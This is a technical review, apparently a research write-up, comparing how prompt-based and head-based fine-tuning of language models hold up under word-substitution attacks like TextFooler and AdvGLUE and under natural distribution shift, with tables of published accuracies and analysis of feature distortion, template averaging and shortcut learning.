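On film reviews, for example, PET has a clean accuracy of 93.4%. LM-BFF has a clean accuracy of 93.2% and an adversarial accuracy of 55.3% at K = 32, and 94.0% and 54.1% at K = 64. PET's clean accuracy is a quarter of the way from the first LM-BFF value to the second, so the baseline adversarial accuracy is 55.0%. PET's adversarial accuracy is 61.7%, which gives it an effective robustness of 6.7 points relative to LM-BFF. The other values in the table are calculated the same way.

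| Method and task | Clean | AdvGLUE | LM-BFF at the same clean accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET, SST-2 | 93.4 | 61.7 | 55.0 | 6.7 |
| iPET, SST-2 | 93.4 | 65.9 | 55.0 | 10.9 |
| PET, MNLI-m | 74.6 | 55.6 | 49.8 | 5.8 |
| iPET, MNLI-m | 76.1 | 60.3 | 48.2 | 12.1 |

Fitting one straight line through all five data points gives values of 5.0 and 6.1 points for PET and 9.2 and 10.3 for iPET. The small number of test items matters more here than the choice of baseline, because it leaves each value uncertain by around ten points, though all the values have the same sign.

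iPET's result needs a further correction because its two folds contain up to 128 labelled examples per class, twice as many as the other few-shot methods had. Against LM-BFF at K = 128, its lead on attacked items is 7.1 points on SST-2 and 8.6 on MNLI-m, even though its clean accuracy is lower on both.

Nookala and colleagues credit this to the unlabelled text, citing earlier work in which unlabelled images improved robustness. The evidence here is weak. PET had no unlabelled text and half as many labels as iPET, yet its average on attacked items was only 0.9 points lower. On QNLI, PET scored 10.5 points higher.

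Nookala and colleagues can't compare the few-shot head with prompts at equal clean accuracy because the head's accuracy is too low. It reaches 85.6% on unaltered film reviews, where LM-BFF's curve begins at 92.6%, and 52.3% on MNLI-m, where the curve begins at 69.1%. Training the head on larger samples would have closed this gap, but they did not do this.

The full-data head lies beyond the other end of the curve, but its accuracy on attacked items can still be compared directly with LM-BFF's. On MNLI-m, LM-BFF at K = 256 scores 53.6% on attacked items and the full-data head scores 51.8%, although the head's clean accuracy is 6.1 points higher and it had about 500 times as many labelled examples. LM-BFF's 1.8-point lead amounts to only two of the 121 public items, and the two models were probably tested on different parts of AdvGLUE, so it isn't evidence that LM-BFF is better. The comparison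 does suggest that several hundred thousand extra labels did little for accuracy on this kind of attacked text. On SST-2, however, the full-data head leads by 3.7 points.

### Do the two studies really disagree?

Raman and colleagues trained a prompt and a head on the same examples and compared their accuracy under attack. The same comparison in Nookala and colleagues' table shows PET beating the few-shot head on all six tests, by 6.3 points on average. PET is also the method most like MVP. Both use several templates, and neither uses unlabelled text or puts solved examples in the input. The main difference is that MVP trains one model on all the templates, while PET trains a separate model for each.

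In the closest available comparison, the studies agree that prompts give higher accuracy on attacked text. PET's clean accuracy is also 12 points higher than the head's, so its result doesn't show an advantage at equal clean accuracy.

LM-BFF did no better than the head on attacked text, and the reason is still unclear. The solved examples in its input are an obvious possible cause, because PET and iPET don't use them and both did better. An altered review may look less like the examples placed beside it, or the model may have learned to rely on comparisons that an attack disrupts. Neither study tested whether the examples were responsible.

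LM-BFF differs from PET in other ways. It uses one template instead of four, and its answer words for film reviews are "great" and "terrible" instead of "good" and "bad". It also trained for 1,000 updates, while each PET model trained for 250. At K = 64 on film reviews, LM-BFF made about 62 passes through the data and each PET model made about 16. Training for so long on so few examples could make a model depend on details that are easy to disturb.

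The single template probably doesn't explain the whole difference. With full training data and only one template, MVP kept about half of its advantage on BoolQ and two thirds of it on AG News. Running LM-BFF without the solved examples, for the same number of updates as PET, would distinguish between most of these explanations with little effort.

### Different attacks

Raman and colleagues' attacks all replace or misspell words. By Wang and colleagues' counts, only about half of AdvGLUE's hidden test items are of this kind. Another third change whole sentences, for instance by rephrasing them, adding a random web address, or attaching "and true is true" to the end. People wrote the remaining 15% or designed the patterns for them. One of these is a review that calls a film perfect but adds that the writer used to find it annoying. A prompt might help with misspellings but not with a sentence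 like that, and we can't tell from MVP's results.

A model can also score lower on AdvGLUE because it resembles the BERT and RoBERTa models that Wang and colleagues used to build the word-level items. On MNLI-m, BERT-large trained on all the data with a classification head scores 85.8% on unaltered items but 28.7% on altered ones, which is worse than guessing among three answers. Trained with LM-BFF on 64 examples per class, it scores 57.8% on unaltered items and 35.5% on altered ones. The LM-BFF version does better on altered items, probably because it makes fewer of the mistakes that those items were chosen to provoke.

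ALBERT was not one of the models used to build AdvGLUE, so this should affect Nookala and colleagues' main results less. They also acknowledge that their prompted models were not tested against attacks designed for them. The models might do considerably worse under such attacks. Researchers still use fixed test sets, however, and *LANTERN* (2026) describes AdvGLUE as a set of static datasets for testing robustness.

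The advantage of a fixed set is that people can check it. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT. They asked people to rate individual word swaps, then estimated that between 96 and 99% of whole attacks did not preserve the text's meaning. Training on similar altered text and adding a processing step afterwards brought the attacks' success rates below 5%.

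If that holds for the attacks in the MVP study, part of the prompt's advantage there comes from tolerating text whose meaning has changed. But a change in meaning doesn't always change the right answer. The students who read attacked BoolQ passages still answered 74% of the questions correctly, and a passage can lose the meaning of several words and still contain the fact needed to answer the question. PET's lead over the few-shot head on AdvGLUE, where people had checked most of the altered items, is also some evidence that prompts help with valid attacks.

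### Different pretrained models

Nookala and colleagues drew their main conclusions from ALBERT, while Raman and colleagues relied mostly on RoBERTa, and this difference may matter. The table compares LM-BFF at K = 64 with the full-data heads that Wang and colleagues tested. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AdvGLUE accuracy.

| Model | SST-2, LM-BFF | SST-2, full-data head | MNLI-m, LM-BFF | MNLI-m, full-data head |
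|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 89.8 / 29.9 | 93.2 / 33.0 | 57.8 / 35.5 | 85.8 / 28.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.5 / 58.8 | 96.0 / 58.5 | 77.5 / 53.5 | 89.7 / 50.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 94.0 / 54.1 | 95.2 / 66.8 | 76.7 / 47.1 | 89.3 / 51.8 |

With ALBERT, LM-BFF scores lower than the full-data head on attacked items in both tasks, by 12.7 points on film reviews. With RoBERTa, it matches the full-data head on film reviews and scores slightly higher on MNLI-m, despite lower clean accuracy and far fewer labels. RoBERTa's relative drop is also smaller with LM-BFF, at 37% against 39% on film reviews and 31% against 43% on MNLI-m. If Nookala and colleagues had used RoBERTa in their main experiment, the plain prompt might have been more robust by their own measure. These comparisons need caution because the two methods were probably tested on different parts of AdvGLUE, and RoBERTa was used in developing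 the items.

Nookala and colleagues also varied ALBERT's size under LM-BFF, from 12 million parameters to 235 million. Accuracy on attacked film reviews rose from 34.2% to 54.1%. On MNLI-m, the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy widened from 19.6 points to 29.6, although they write that it narrows on both tasks as the model grows. It widened mainly because the smallest model was at chance on attacked items and not far above chance on unaltered ones.

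The smallest ALBERT with a prompt and the largest with a few-shot head both score 85.6% on clean film reviews. On attacked reviews, the small model scores 34.2% and the large one 56.2%. That 22-point gap between two sizes of one model is larger than PET's largest lead over the few-shot head on the six tests, which is 17.9 points.

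## What makes prompt-tuned models harder to attack?

Replacing a classification head with a prompt changes several things at once. The model has no new random weights, its task resembles its pretraining, it outputs meaningful words, and in MVP it averages over four templates. Raman and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these changes by training modified versions of both methods and attacking them. Their clearest finding is that the large, randomly initialized layer in RoBERTa's head makes the model easier to attack. Much of the prompt's remaining advantage may come from averaging over templates.

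All the modified models trained on the full BoolQ and AG News datasets, so applying the results to a model trained on a few dozen examples is an inference. The table gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler. The weight counts are calculated from layer sizes and exclude bias terms.

| Model | New random weights on BoolQ | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full head | 591,360 | 28.2 | 42.8 |
| Head without its dense layer | 1,536 | 37.4 | 46.7 |
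| Answer words read at the front marker | 0 | 36.5 | 47.2 |
| Linear probing first, no dense layer | 0 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| Linear probing first, random dense layer | 589,824 | 33.9 | 44.2 |
| Prompt, one template | 0 | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| Prompt, four templates | 0 | 42.9 | 51.4 |
| Prompt, four templates, first names as answer words | 0 | 42.1 | 50.3 |

### Random weights in the head

Removing the dense layer from RoBERTa's head, which leaves only the small final layer, raises accuracy under attack by 9.2 points on BoolQ and 3.9 on AG News.

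Two other versions have no random weights. One uses the pretrained output layer to score the answer words, but reads the scores at the marker in front of the text instead of at a blank. The other begins with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and fits a simple classifier to its summary of each text. The fitted weights become the final layer before ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

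Both versions are about as robust as the head without its dense layer, so the 1,536 random weights left in that head seem to do little harm. Raman and colleagues blame randomly initialized parameters in general, but their results suggest that the problem is specifically the dense layer. The model that starts with linear probing loses 3.6 points on BoolQ and 2.3 on AG News when a random dense layer is added.

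The dense layer can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's head doesn't have one. In Raman and colleagues' set-up, BERT's only new weights for a two-class task are a single 768 × 2 layer. The prompt still made BERT about 9 points more robust on both datasets.

Some of the gains that Raman and colleagues describe in their text are larger than those in their tables. They write that removing the dense layer, or reading the answer words at the front marker, improves robustness by about 8% on average. Averaged over TextFooler and TextBugger, the two changes add about 8 points each on BoolQ, but only about 4 and 5 points on AG News. They also report a gain of over 10% for linear probing with a random dense layer, but its largest gain over the full head is 5.7 points, on BoolQ under TextFooler. Relative to the full head's accuracy, the gain exceeds 10% on BoolQ but not on AG News.

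Adding random weights to the prompt-based model would be the most direct test. Raman and colleagues write in their introduction that this sharply reduces robustness, but they give no figures.

### How a random head can distort pretrained features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), a study of image classifiers under natural shift, gave Raman and colleagues the idea that a random head might cause harm. A pretrained network computes numbers, called features, from each input and passes them to the head. Kumar and colleagues argue that fine-tuning with a random head changes useful features before the head has learned to use them.

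Their theory uses a simplified model in which a matrix B turns an input x into features and a head v turns the features into a prediction, v · Bx. If the correct output is y and the loss is the squared error, the gradient for B on one example is

2 (v · Bx − y) v xᵀ

Training changes B in the opposite direction, which leads to the problem in four steps:

1. A random head makes poor predictions, so the error in brackets is large and B gets large updates from the start.
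2. The updates are proportional to v, so the features initially move in a direction that depends on the head's random values.
3. The updates are also proportional to xᵀ, so they change the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs. In all other directions, the features stay as pretraining left them.
4. The head ends up fitting the features that moved. When a new input depends on features that didn't move, the head and the features no longer match.

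A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Each input has two parts, a and b, and the correct output is a + b. Pretraining has produced a feature equal to a + b, so the head only needs to multiply it by 1. Suppose b = 0 in every training example and the head's weight starts at 3.

Fine-tuning could solve the task by lowering the head from 3 to 1, but it changes the head and the feature together. With very small steps, it ends with a head of about 2.85 and a feature of about 0.35a + b. This gets every training example right, because 2.85 × 0.35 is about 1, but a new input with a = 0 and b = 1 gets a prediction of about 2.85 instead of 1.

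Linear probing avoids this error because it moves the head to 1 while the feature is frozen, which leaves fine-tuning nothing to correct. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning must make errors outside the directions covered by the training data. Their lower bound on the error grows with the distance between the initial head and the ideal one. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem.

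Their experiments support the argument under natural shift. Across ten sets of shifted images, accuracy averaged 59.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.9% when linear probing came first. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test images more than those of shifted ones, as the theory predicts. Starting with linear probing made the movement about 17 times smaller.

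### Does distortion explain the attacks?

The theory only partly fits the MVP results. If a random final layer damages the features, a model that starts with linear probing should be more robust than one with a random final layer and no dense layer. Under TextFooler, the two differ by at most 0.2 points on both datasets. Under TextBugger, linear probing leads by 0.8 points on BoolQ and 2.0 on AG News. With 1,000 test items, differences this small could easily be noise.

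The result for the version with a random dense layer is also puzzling. Linear probing fits the final layer to the pretrained features, but the random dense layer scrambles those features before they reach the final layer, so the fitted weights should be of little use. Yet this model does 5.7 points better on BoolQ than the one with the full head.

The size of the final layer's weights might explain the MVP result. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 text datasets, including BoolQ, and found that linear probing makes these weights much larger. On RTE, their overall size grew from about 0.8 to 31. With a large final layer, a small change in the features causes a large change in the output, so fine-tuning can fit the labels without changing the features much. When they artificially enlarged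 the weights, the features changed less. They did not attack their models, so this explanation remains untested.

Smaller feature changes don't always make a model harder to attack. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) fine-tuned image classifiers, with or without a first stage of linear probing, and attacked them with small changes to the pixels. The table gives the classifiers' adversarial accuracy in per cent.

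| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linear probing first |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | 41.6 | 19.3 |
| Living-17 | 15.6 | 21.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the features more on all three datasets, but it was more robust on two of them. On the sketches, its adversarial accuracy was more than twice as high, though its clean accuracy was lower (76.1% against 89.9%). Trivedi and colleagues suggest that keeping a model close to its linear probe can stop it from learning the more complex features that robustness requires.

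Attacks also differ from the natural shift for which Kumar and colleagues developed their argument. They note that their error measure can be read as a worst case over all inputs of limited size, which is closer to an attack. But TextFooler starts from a real text and keeps most of its words. Its changes would exploit distortion only if they moved the text in directions that the training data didn't cover, and none of these studies measured whether they do.

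The amount of fine-tuning may also matter. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, measured the robustness of image classifiers repeatedly during training. On images of everyday objects, accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% after roughly 400 updates, then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy stayed high. They attribute the fall to features that help with the new task but are easy to attack. This may also help explain the head's weakness, since a model that starts far from a solution may have to learn more of these features.

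### Match with the pretraining task

Raman and colleagues' second explanation is that a prompt keeps the model doing what it did in pretraining. To test this, they trained the prompt and head models from random weights, using one template for the prompt. The prompt's advantage disappeared. On BoolQ, accuracy under TextFooler was 11.7% with the prompt and 14.8% with the head, and on AG News it was 12.2% and 13.4%. The head's lead is within the variation between runs.

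The prompt therefore has an advantage only when the model is pretrained. The first explanation also predicts this, because a random head can't distort pretrained features that don't exist, and removing its random weights makes little difference when the whole network is random. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their random-weights hypothesis applies only to pretrained models, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

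A better test compares two models that both use the pretrained output layer. One predicts the answer word at the front marker, and the other at a blank, as in pretraining. If filling a blank makes a model more robust, the model with the blank should do better. With one template, the blank scores 35.9% on BoolQ and the marker 36.5%, while on AG News the blank scores 48.6% and the marker 47.2%. Under TextBugger, the blank is also slightly behind on BoolQ and slightly ahead on AG News.

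The gaps of about one point are too small to support either side. The result suggests that much of a prompt's benefit comes from using pretrained output weights, and that applying them at a blank adds little. It doesn't rule out a broader form of the second explanation, because the output weights also come from pretraining.

### The meaning of the answer words

The third explanation is that words such as "true" and "false" make predictions harder to change because their meanings fit the classes. Raman and colleagues replaced the answer words with first names, such as "jack" and "john". Accuracy under TextFooler fell by only 0.8 points on BoolQ and 1.1 on AG News. They also used empty slots in RoBERTa's vocabulary, which have no learned meaning, as answer words, and the model still reached 41.2% on BoolQ.

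The meaning of the words therefore contributes little when thousands of labels are available. The template's wording doesn't matter much either. On BoolQ, the nonsense template "Ruby emerald ____" scored 36.8%, within the range of scores for the four ordinary templates.

We can't assume these results hold for small training sets, where Le Scao and Rush's experiments suggest that the meaning of the answer words matters more for clean accuracy. If a model that uses first names as answer words has barely learned the task, its accuracy under attack will also be low.

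### Averaging over templates

The prompt with four templates is clearly more robust than any of the repaired heads, but unlike them it averages several predictions.

Averaging scores across templates can make an attack harder because the attacker has to find changes that work against several templates at once. Suppose that with each of four templates the correct answer scores 1 point higher than the wrong one. An attacker finds a synonym that lowers this margin by 2 points with the first template and by 0.2 with each of the others. A model that uses only the first template now gives the wrong answer, but a model that averages all four is still right because its margin falls only to 0.35.

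On BoolQ, averaging over four templates accounts for between 30% and about half of the prompt's 14.7-point lead over the full head under TextFooler, depending on the baseline. Accuracy is 42.9% with four templates and 35.9% with one, a gain of 7 points. The one-template result uses "I think ____", the weakest of the four. The others score 36.1, 38.1 and 38.5% on their own. The gain is 5.7 points, or about 40% of the lead, over the four templates' mean of 37.2%, and 4.4 points, or 30%, over the best template.

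The gain from adding templates is less regular on AG News. Accuracy is 48.6% with one template, 50.8% with two, 48.4% with three and 51.4% with four. Only BoolQ shows the steady improvement that Raman and colleagues describe.

The next table splits the prompt's lead over the full head into three steps, calculated from the published accuracies under TextFooler. For BoolQ, it uses the average of the four single templates. AG News has a published result for only one.

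| Change | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the dense layer from the head | +9.2 | +3.9 |
| Replace the smaller head with a prompt and one template | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| Average four templates | +5.7 | +2.8 |
| Total | +14.7 | +8.6 |

The middle row shows the effect of the prompt alone, without averaging or the harm from the dense layer. This effect is about zero on BoolQ and small on AG News. Each figure has an error of a few points, so these experiments could have missed a modest effect.

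Raman and colleagues argue that averaging isn't the fundamental reason for the prompt's robustness, since one template already beats the full head by a wide margin. It does, but the smaller head beats the full head by just as much on BoolQ. They also point out that a prompt with first names as answer words is more robust than the smaller head (42.1% against 37.4% on BoolQ), although both learn about the same number of new weights, and they attribute this difference to the match with pretraining. But the model with first names averages four templates and the smaller head makes one prediction, so averaging could explain the whole difference.

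The experiments lack a control in which the model with a head also averages over templates. Researchers could add the same four templates to the text, remove the dense layer, and average the head's scores over the four versions. If this model reached about 43% on BoolQ, the match with pretraining would explain little of the difference. If it stayed near 37%, averaging would help only when the model fills in a blank, which would be good evidence for the pretraining explanation. Averaging four separately trained heads would be a less exact comparison, because MVP trains one model on all its templates.

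Using several answer words per class helps in a similar way. With four templates, increasing the number of answer words from one to four raises accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 42.9% to 46.1% on BoolQ and from 51.4% to 54.0% on AG News. With a single template, the gain on BoolQ is only 1.5 points.

Later work also supports combining prompts. *CR-UTP* (2024) hid many of the words in a text and had several prompts vote on its class. Accuracy rose and varied less as the number of prompts increased. Combining prompts might also explain PET's good results on AdvGLUE, if its scores do come from the combined models.

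Whether the robustness comes from the prompt or from averaging matters in practice only when choosing between methods, because a smaller head with averaging might work just as well.

### What changes with few examples?

Kumar and colleagues' argument gives one reason to expect a larger effect on small training sets. In the simplified model, 32 training reviews cover at most 32 directions, however many the inputs have. Even ordinary test reviews will then lie partly in directions where the features didn't change, so distortion can reduce clean accuracy as well as accuracy on unusual text. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier image experiments in which linear probing could beat fine-tuning with very few examples, but fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 per class.

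The effect may be smaller, however, because a small training set often means fewer updates, and features can't move far in a short training run. When Raman and colleagues' head-tuned model failed on 60 news items, the cause may have been a head with too little training to use the features, rather than damage to the features.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) provide the best few-shot evidence on how much a pretrained model has to change. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with prompts on 14 tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per class, and compared the results with a simplified classifier. This classifier leaves the pretrained model unchanged and uses only the directions in which its outputs would change if training adjusted its weights slightly. If the classifier does nearly as well as fine-tuning, the task can be solved without changing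 the pretrained model much.

The simplified classifier came close to ordinary fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On film reviews with 16 examples per class, it reached 88.3%, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. On a task that sorts questions by type, where the template was only a colon, it reached 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. Further measurements suggested that fine-tuning stayed close to the pretrained model on 8 tasks.

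Malladi and colleagues also tried the simplified classifier with a head that they had first fitted by linear probing. This version scored up to 16 points below fine-tuning on tasks where the version with a prompt scored only 3 points below. This favours the pretraining explanation more than the MVP ablations do, because the prompt had an advantage even over a head that didn't start from random values.

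However, Malladi and colleagues measured their models' accuracy on clean inputs, not under attack. On AG News, where Raman and colleagues found the largest saving in labels, prompt-based training with the usual optimizer also moved the model further from its pretrained state than the theory allows. A direct test would repeat the ablations with 16 to 256 examples per class, using the same number of updates and the same averaging for every model.

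### Other pretrained models

The effect of fine-tuning on robustness also depends on the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten pairs of models before and after fine-tuning, using six attacks and four datasets. Robustness fell in all eight pairs with a BERT-type design and rose in both pairs based on ELECTRA. This may be because ELECTRA learns in pretraining to detect words that another model has replaced, which resembles resisting a word-substitution attack, but two pairs are too few to establish this.

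Model size may matter too. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned OPT, a family of left-to-right language models, on long film reviews with and without a classification head. Their attack uses the model's gradients to choose replacement words. Without a head, it changed 23.0% of the correct predictions at 125 million parameters and 19.2% at 350 million. With a head, its success rate was about 8 points higher at both sizes. From 1.3 billion parameters upwards, the two versions differed by no more than 1.4 points. These success rates are relative drops in accuracy, so they don't compare models at equal clean accuracy, but they raise the possibility that a new head does less harm in larger models.

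## Does the advantage hold when test data shift naturally?

Prompt-based fine-tuning can also help under natural shift, when the test data come from a different source but have not been altered. It helps mostly when labelled examples are scarce, but the two main studies disagree about how quickly the advantage fades as examples are added. On sentiment tasks, Liu and colleagues found essentially no advantage beyond about 130 examples, while Raman and colleagues' results still show a lead of about 2.5 points at 1,000.

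### A gain that fades with more labels

Liu and colleagues used 14 datasets covering sentiment, inference (whether one sentence follows from another) and extractive question answering (finding the answer inside a passage). They compared prompts with heads only on sentiment and inference, because extractive question answering does not suit models that fill in blanks. Both methods started from BERT-base.

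They retuned the learning rate and batch size at each training-set size before interpolating between sizes. They made about 16 runs per size for inference and 26 for sentiment, and kept the model that did best on held-out data from the training source. Retuning avoids the fixed settings that may have undertrained the head on the MVP study's smallest samples. But selecting models this way makes both methods look better than they would in practice, since someone with 100 labels has no large held-out set for choosing the best of 16 runs.

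With few examples, the prompt-tuned models needed fewer labels to reach a given clean accuracy and were more robust on average across the shifted test sets. Both gains shrank as the training set grew. The two methods gave essentially the same results by about 1,000 examples for natural language inference (roughly K = 330) and 130 for sentiment (K = 65). Liu and colleagues published the curves only as plots, so the early gains can't be stated exactly.

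Results also differed across the test sets included in the average. When models were trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, another set of sentence pairs with the same three labels, the prompt still reduced the number of labeled examples needed but did not improve robustness.

Seeing less of the training source is not enough to make a model robust. If few-shot models were robust because they had little chance to pick up the quirks of one source, a model that has seen no examples should be at least as robust. Liu and colleagues tested this with untrained prompts on BERT-base and text-davinci-001, a much larger OpenAI model, and found that accuracy under shift lay on or below the trend of the prompt-tuned models.

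Two other ways of saving labels gave equally mixed results:

| Change | Labels needed | Robustness, sentiment | Robustness, inference | Robustness, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instead of head | Fewer, on small samples | Better, on small samples | Better, on small samples | Not tested |
| Larger BERT (2 to 24 layers) | Fewer | Better | About the same | About the same |
| More pretraining text (10 million to 1 billion tokens) | Fewer | Better | Better | About the same |

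On one pair of datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, larger models were even less robust. SST-2 consists of single sentences averaging about 19 words, and IMDb of whole reviews averaging about 234 (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*). Larger BERT models trained on SST-2 were more accurate on SST-2 but no more accurate on IMDb, so at any given SST-2 accuracy they did worse on IMDb than smaller ones. Sample efficiency and robustness are separate properties, and a method that improves one may not change the other.

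### A lead that remains at 1,000 examples

Raman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets and tested every model on all five. Four contain film reviews (SST-2, IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Movie Rationales), and the fifth contains Amazon reviews. They also tried a head that starts with linear probing. The averages below are calculated from their table of 25 results per method.

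| Method | Same dataset (5 results) | Different dataset (20 results) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 91.3 | 86.7 | 4.6 |
| Head, linear probing first | 91.8 | 87.4 | 4.4 |
| Prompt | 91.6 | 89.2 | 2.4 |

The prompt leads the ordinary head by 2.5 points on shifted data but by only 0.3 on unshifted data. Since their accuracies on unshifted data are almost equal, most of the lead on shifted data is effective robustness. Raman and colleagues report a lead of 2 points and an average of 89.65% for the prompt. They describe this average as covering 20 evaluations, but it also includes the five unshifted results, which reduces the lead.

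Prompt-based fine-tuning is ahead on all 20 shifted pairs, by 0.1 to 4.4 points. This is weaker evidence than 20 independent comparisons would be, because the 20 results for each method come from five training sets. Raman and colleagues also give a single figure per pair, with no measure of variation between runs.

Some of the shifts are also very mild. Yuan and colleagues scored how similar sentiment datasets are in content, on a scale up to 100, and SST and IMDb got 84.6, one of the highest scores of any pair. They warn that such pairs hardly test shift. In the MVP study, a head trained on Rotten Tomatoes scores 92.1% on SST-2, while a head trained on SST-2 itself scores 91.2%. Both datasets draw on the same website. The prompt still leads by about 2.7 points on average across the eight pairs that combine film reviews with Amazon reviews, where the shift is clearer, so the mild pairs do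 not inflate its lead. A similarity score based on content can also miss differences that matter, such as the length of the reviews in Liu and colleagues' reversal.

### Why the two studies differ

The choice of datasets doesn't explain the disagreement. In the MVP study, the closest match to Liu and colleagues' sentiment tests is training on SST-2 or IMDb and testing on the other dataset and on Amazon reviews. The prompt's lead averages 2.9 points across those four train-test pairs, though the two studies used different collections of Amazon reviews.

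A more likely cause is the randomly initialized dense layer in RoBERTa's head, which BERT's head usually lacks. Removing that layer and starting with linear probing recovers 0.8 of the 2.5 points here.

Other results with RoBERTa fit this explanation. Le Scao and Rush found that prompting saved an average of about 3,500 labels on MNLI, which would be impossible if the two learning curves met at 1,000 examples. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama et al., 2021) still found the prompt ahead on clean accuracy, at 84.3% against 81.4%, with RoBERTa-large trained on about 1,500 MNLI examples. The prompt's advantage may last longer when the alternative is a large random head.

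The remaining 1.7 points could come from MVP's averaging over four templates. The heads have no such averaging, and Liu and colleagues don't mention using it. The prompt's smaller batches could also matter, because with 1,000 examples the prompt gets 125 updates per pass through the data, while the head gets 32. The head still learns its own dataset almost as well as the prompt does, but the extra updates might affect how well a model performs on data from other sources. Rerunning the test with one template, a small head and retuned settings would show whether any of the lead comes from the prompt itself.

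### Shortcuts learned from a few examples

A model can fail on a new source because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has little to do with the task. In MNLI, when two sentences share most of their words, the first usually implies the second. A model can therefore score well by counting shared words, but it would then wrongly label "The president advised the doctor" as implying "The doctor advised the president."

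*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced a test set called HANS to expose this habit. Half of its sentence pairs follow the shared-words rule and half break it, so a model that uses only the rule scores 100% on the first half, 0% on the second and 50% overall. Most of the models in that study could in theory handle HANS but failed on it after training on MNLI.

Utama and colleagues tracked this shortcut while fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with a prompt on 16 to 512 examples per class (K). They did the same for two other tasks with comparable trick tests, using PAWS for paraphrased questions (QQP) and Scramble for SNLI. The table gives median results, with K = 512 for the trained models. Scores are F1 for QQP and PAWS and accuracy for the rest.

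| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no training | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Prompt, penalty on weight changes | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Head | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Training improves the models on ordinary items but makes them worse on every test designed to trick them. On one part of HANS, median accuracy rose to 100% on pairs that obey the rule and fell below 10% on pairs that break it. Utama and colleagues attribute the drop to training samples with few or no counterexamples. Changing the number of passes through the data made little difference, so the cause seems to be the examples rather than the amount of training.

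The fall in HANS accuracy from 62.6% to 54.8% is better evidence than the untrained model's higher score on HANS than on MNLI, since guessing gives 50% on HANS and 33% on MNLI. After training, the prompt beats the head by 2.2 points on HANS and 0.3 on Scramble, but both methods end up close to 50%, so using a prompt gives little protection against a shortcut that the model learns from the labels.

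Utama and colleagues had more success with a penalty that keeps the weights near their pretrained values. If θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* its value before fine-tuning and L_FT the ordinary training loss, they minimise

L = α · L_FT + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α gives the ordinary loss more influence as training goes on. The penalty grows with the square of each weight's distance from its starting value, so training makes large changes only where they substantially reduce the ordinary loss. On HANS, the penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost in training, but it lowered MNLI by 1.6 points. The benefit was largest at around K = 32. Freezing the lower 18 of the model's 24 layers was less reliable. It raised the HANS score to 61.6% but lowered MNLI to 76.5% and worsened the Scramble result.

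A very small training set does not prevent the problem. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) found that a RoBERTa-large model prompt-tuned on 16 MNLI examples per class scored 98.7% on HANS pairs that follow the rule and 7.4% on pairs that break it. The average, about 53%, is no better than that of Utama and colleagues' model at K = 512.

Whether a model learns a shortcut also depends on which shortcut it is. In COPA, where the model chooses between two possible causes or effects, some correct answers contain telltale words. Kavumba and colleagues found that with 32 examples or fewer, accuracy on items with and without these words differed by at most 2 points. With 100 examples, the gap was 4.6 points, which suggests that the model had begun to use the telltale words.

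Kavumba and colleagues' third result, for MNLI, is doubtful. To find cues that give away the label, they trained a RoBERTa classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, and it reached 90.1% accuracy. Earlier work had found 53.9%, and Wang and colleagues report 89.7% for RoBERTa-large with both sentences. A model is unlikely to do better with half of the input, so an error in the set-up seems likely. If so, the items classed as free of cues may just be the hard ones, and the prompt-tuned model's 31-point deficit on them is weak evidence that it relies on shortcuts.

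### Do larger models avoid the shortcut?

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, ran a similar experiment on OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, using prompts and 2 to 128 training examples. As Utama and colleagues would predict, more examples improved the smallest models' accuracy on the training task, but their accuracy on HANS stayed low. The larger models' accuracy on HANS rose with more examples. With just 16 MNLI examples, most runs of models with at least 6.7 billion parameters did at least as well on HANS as on MNLI.

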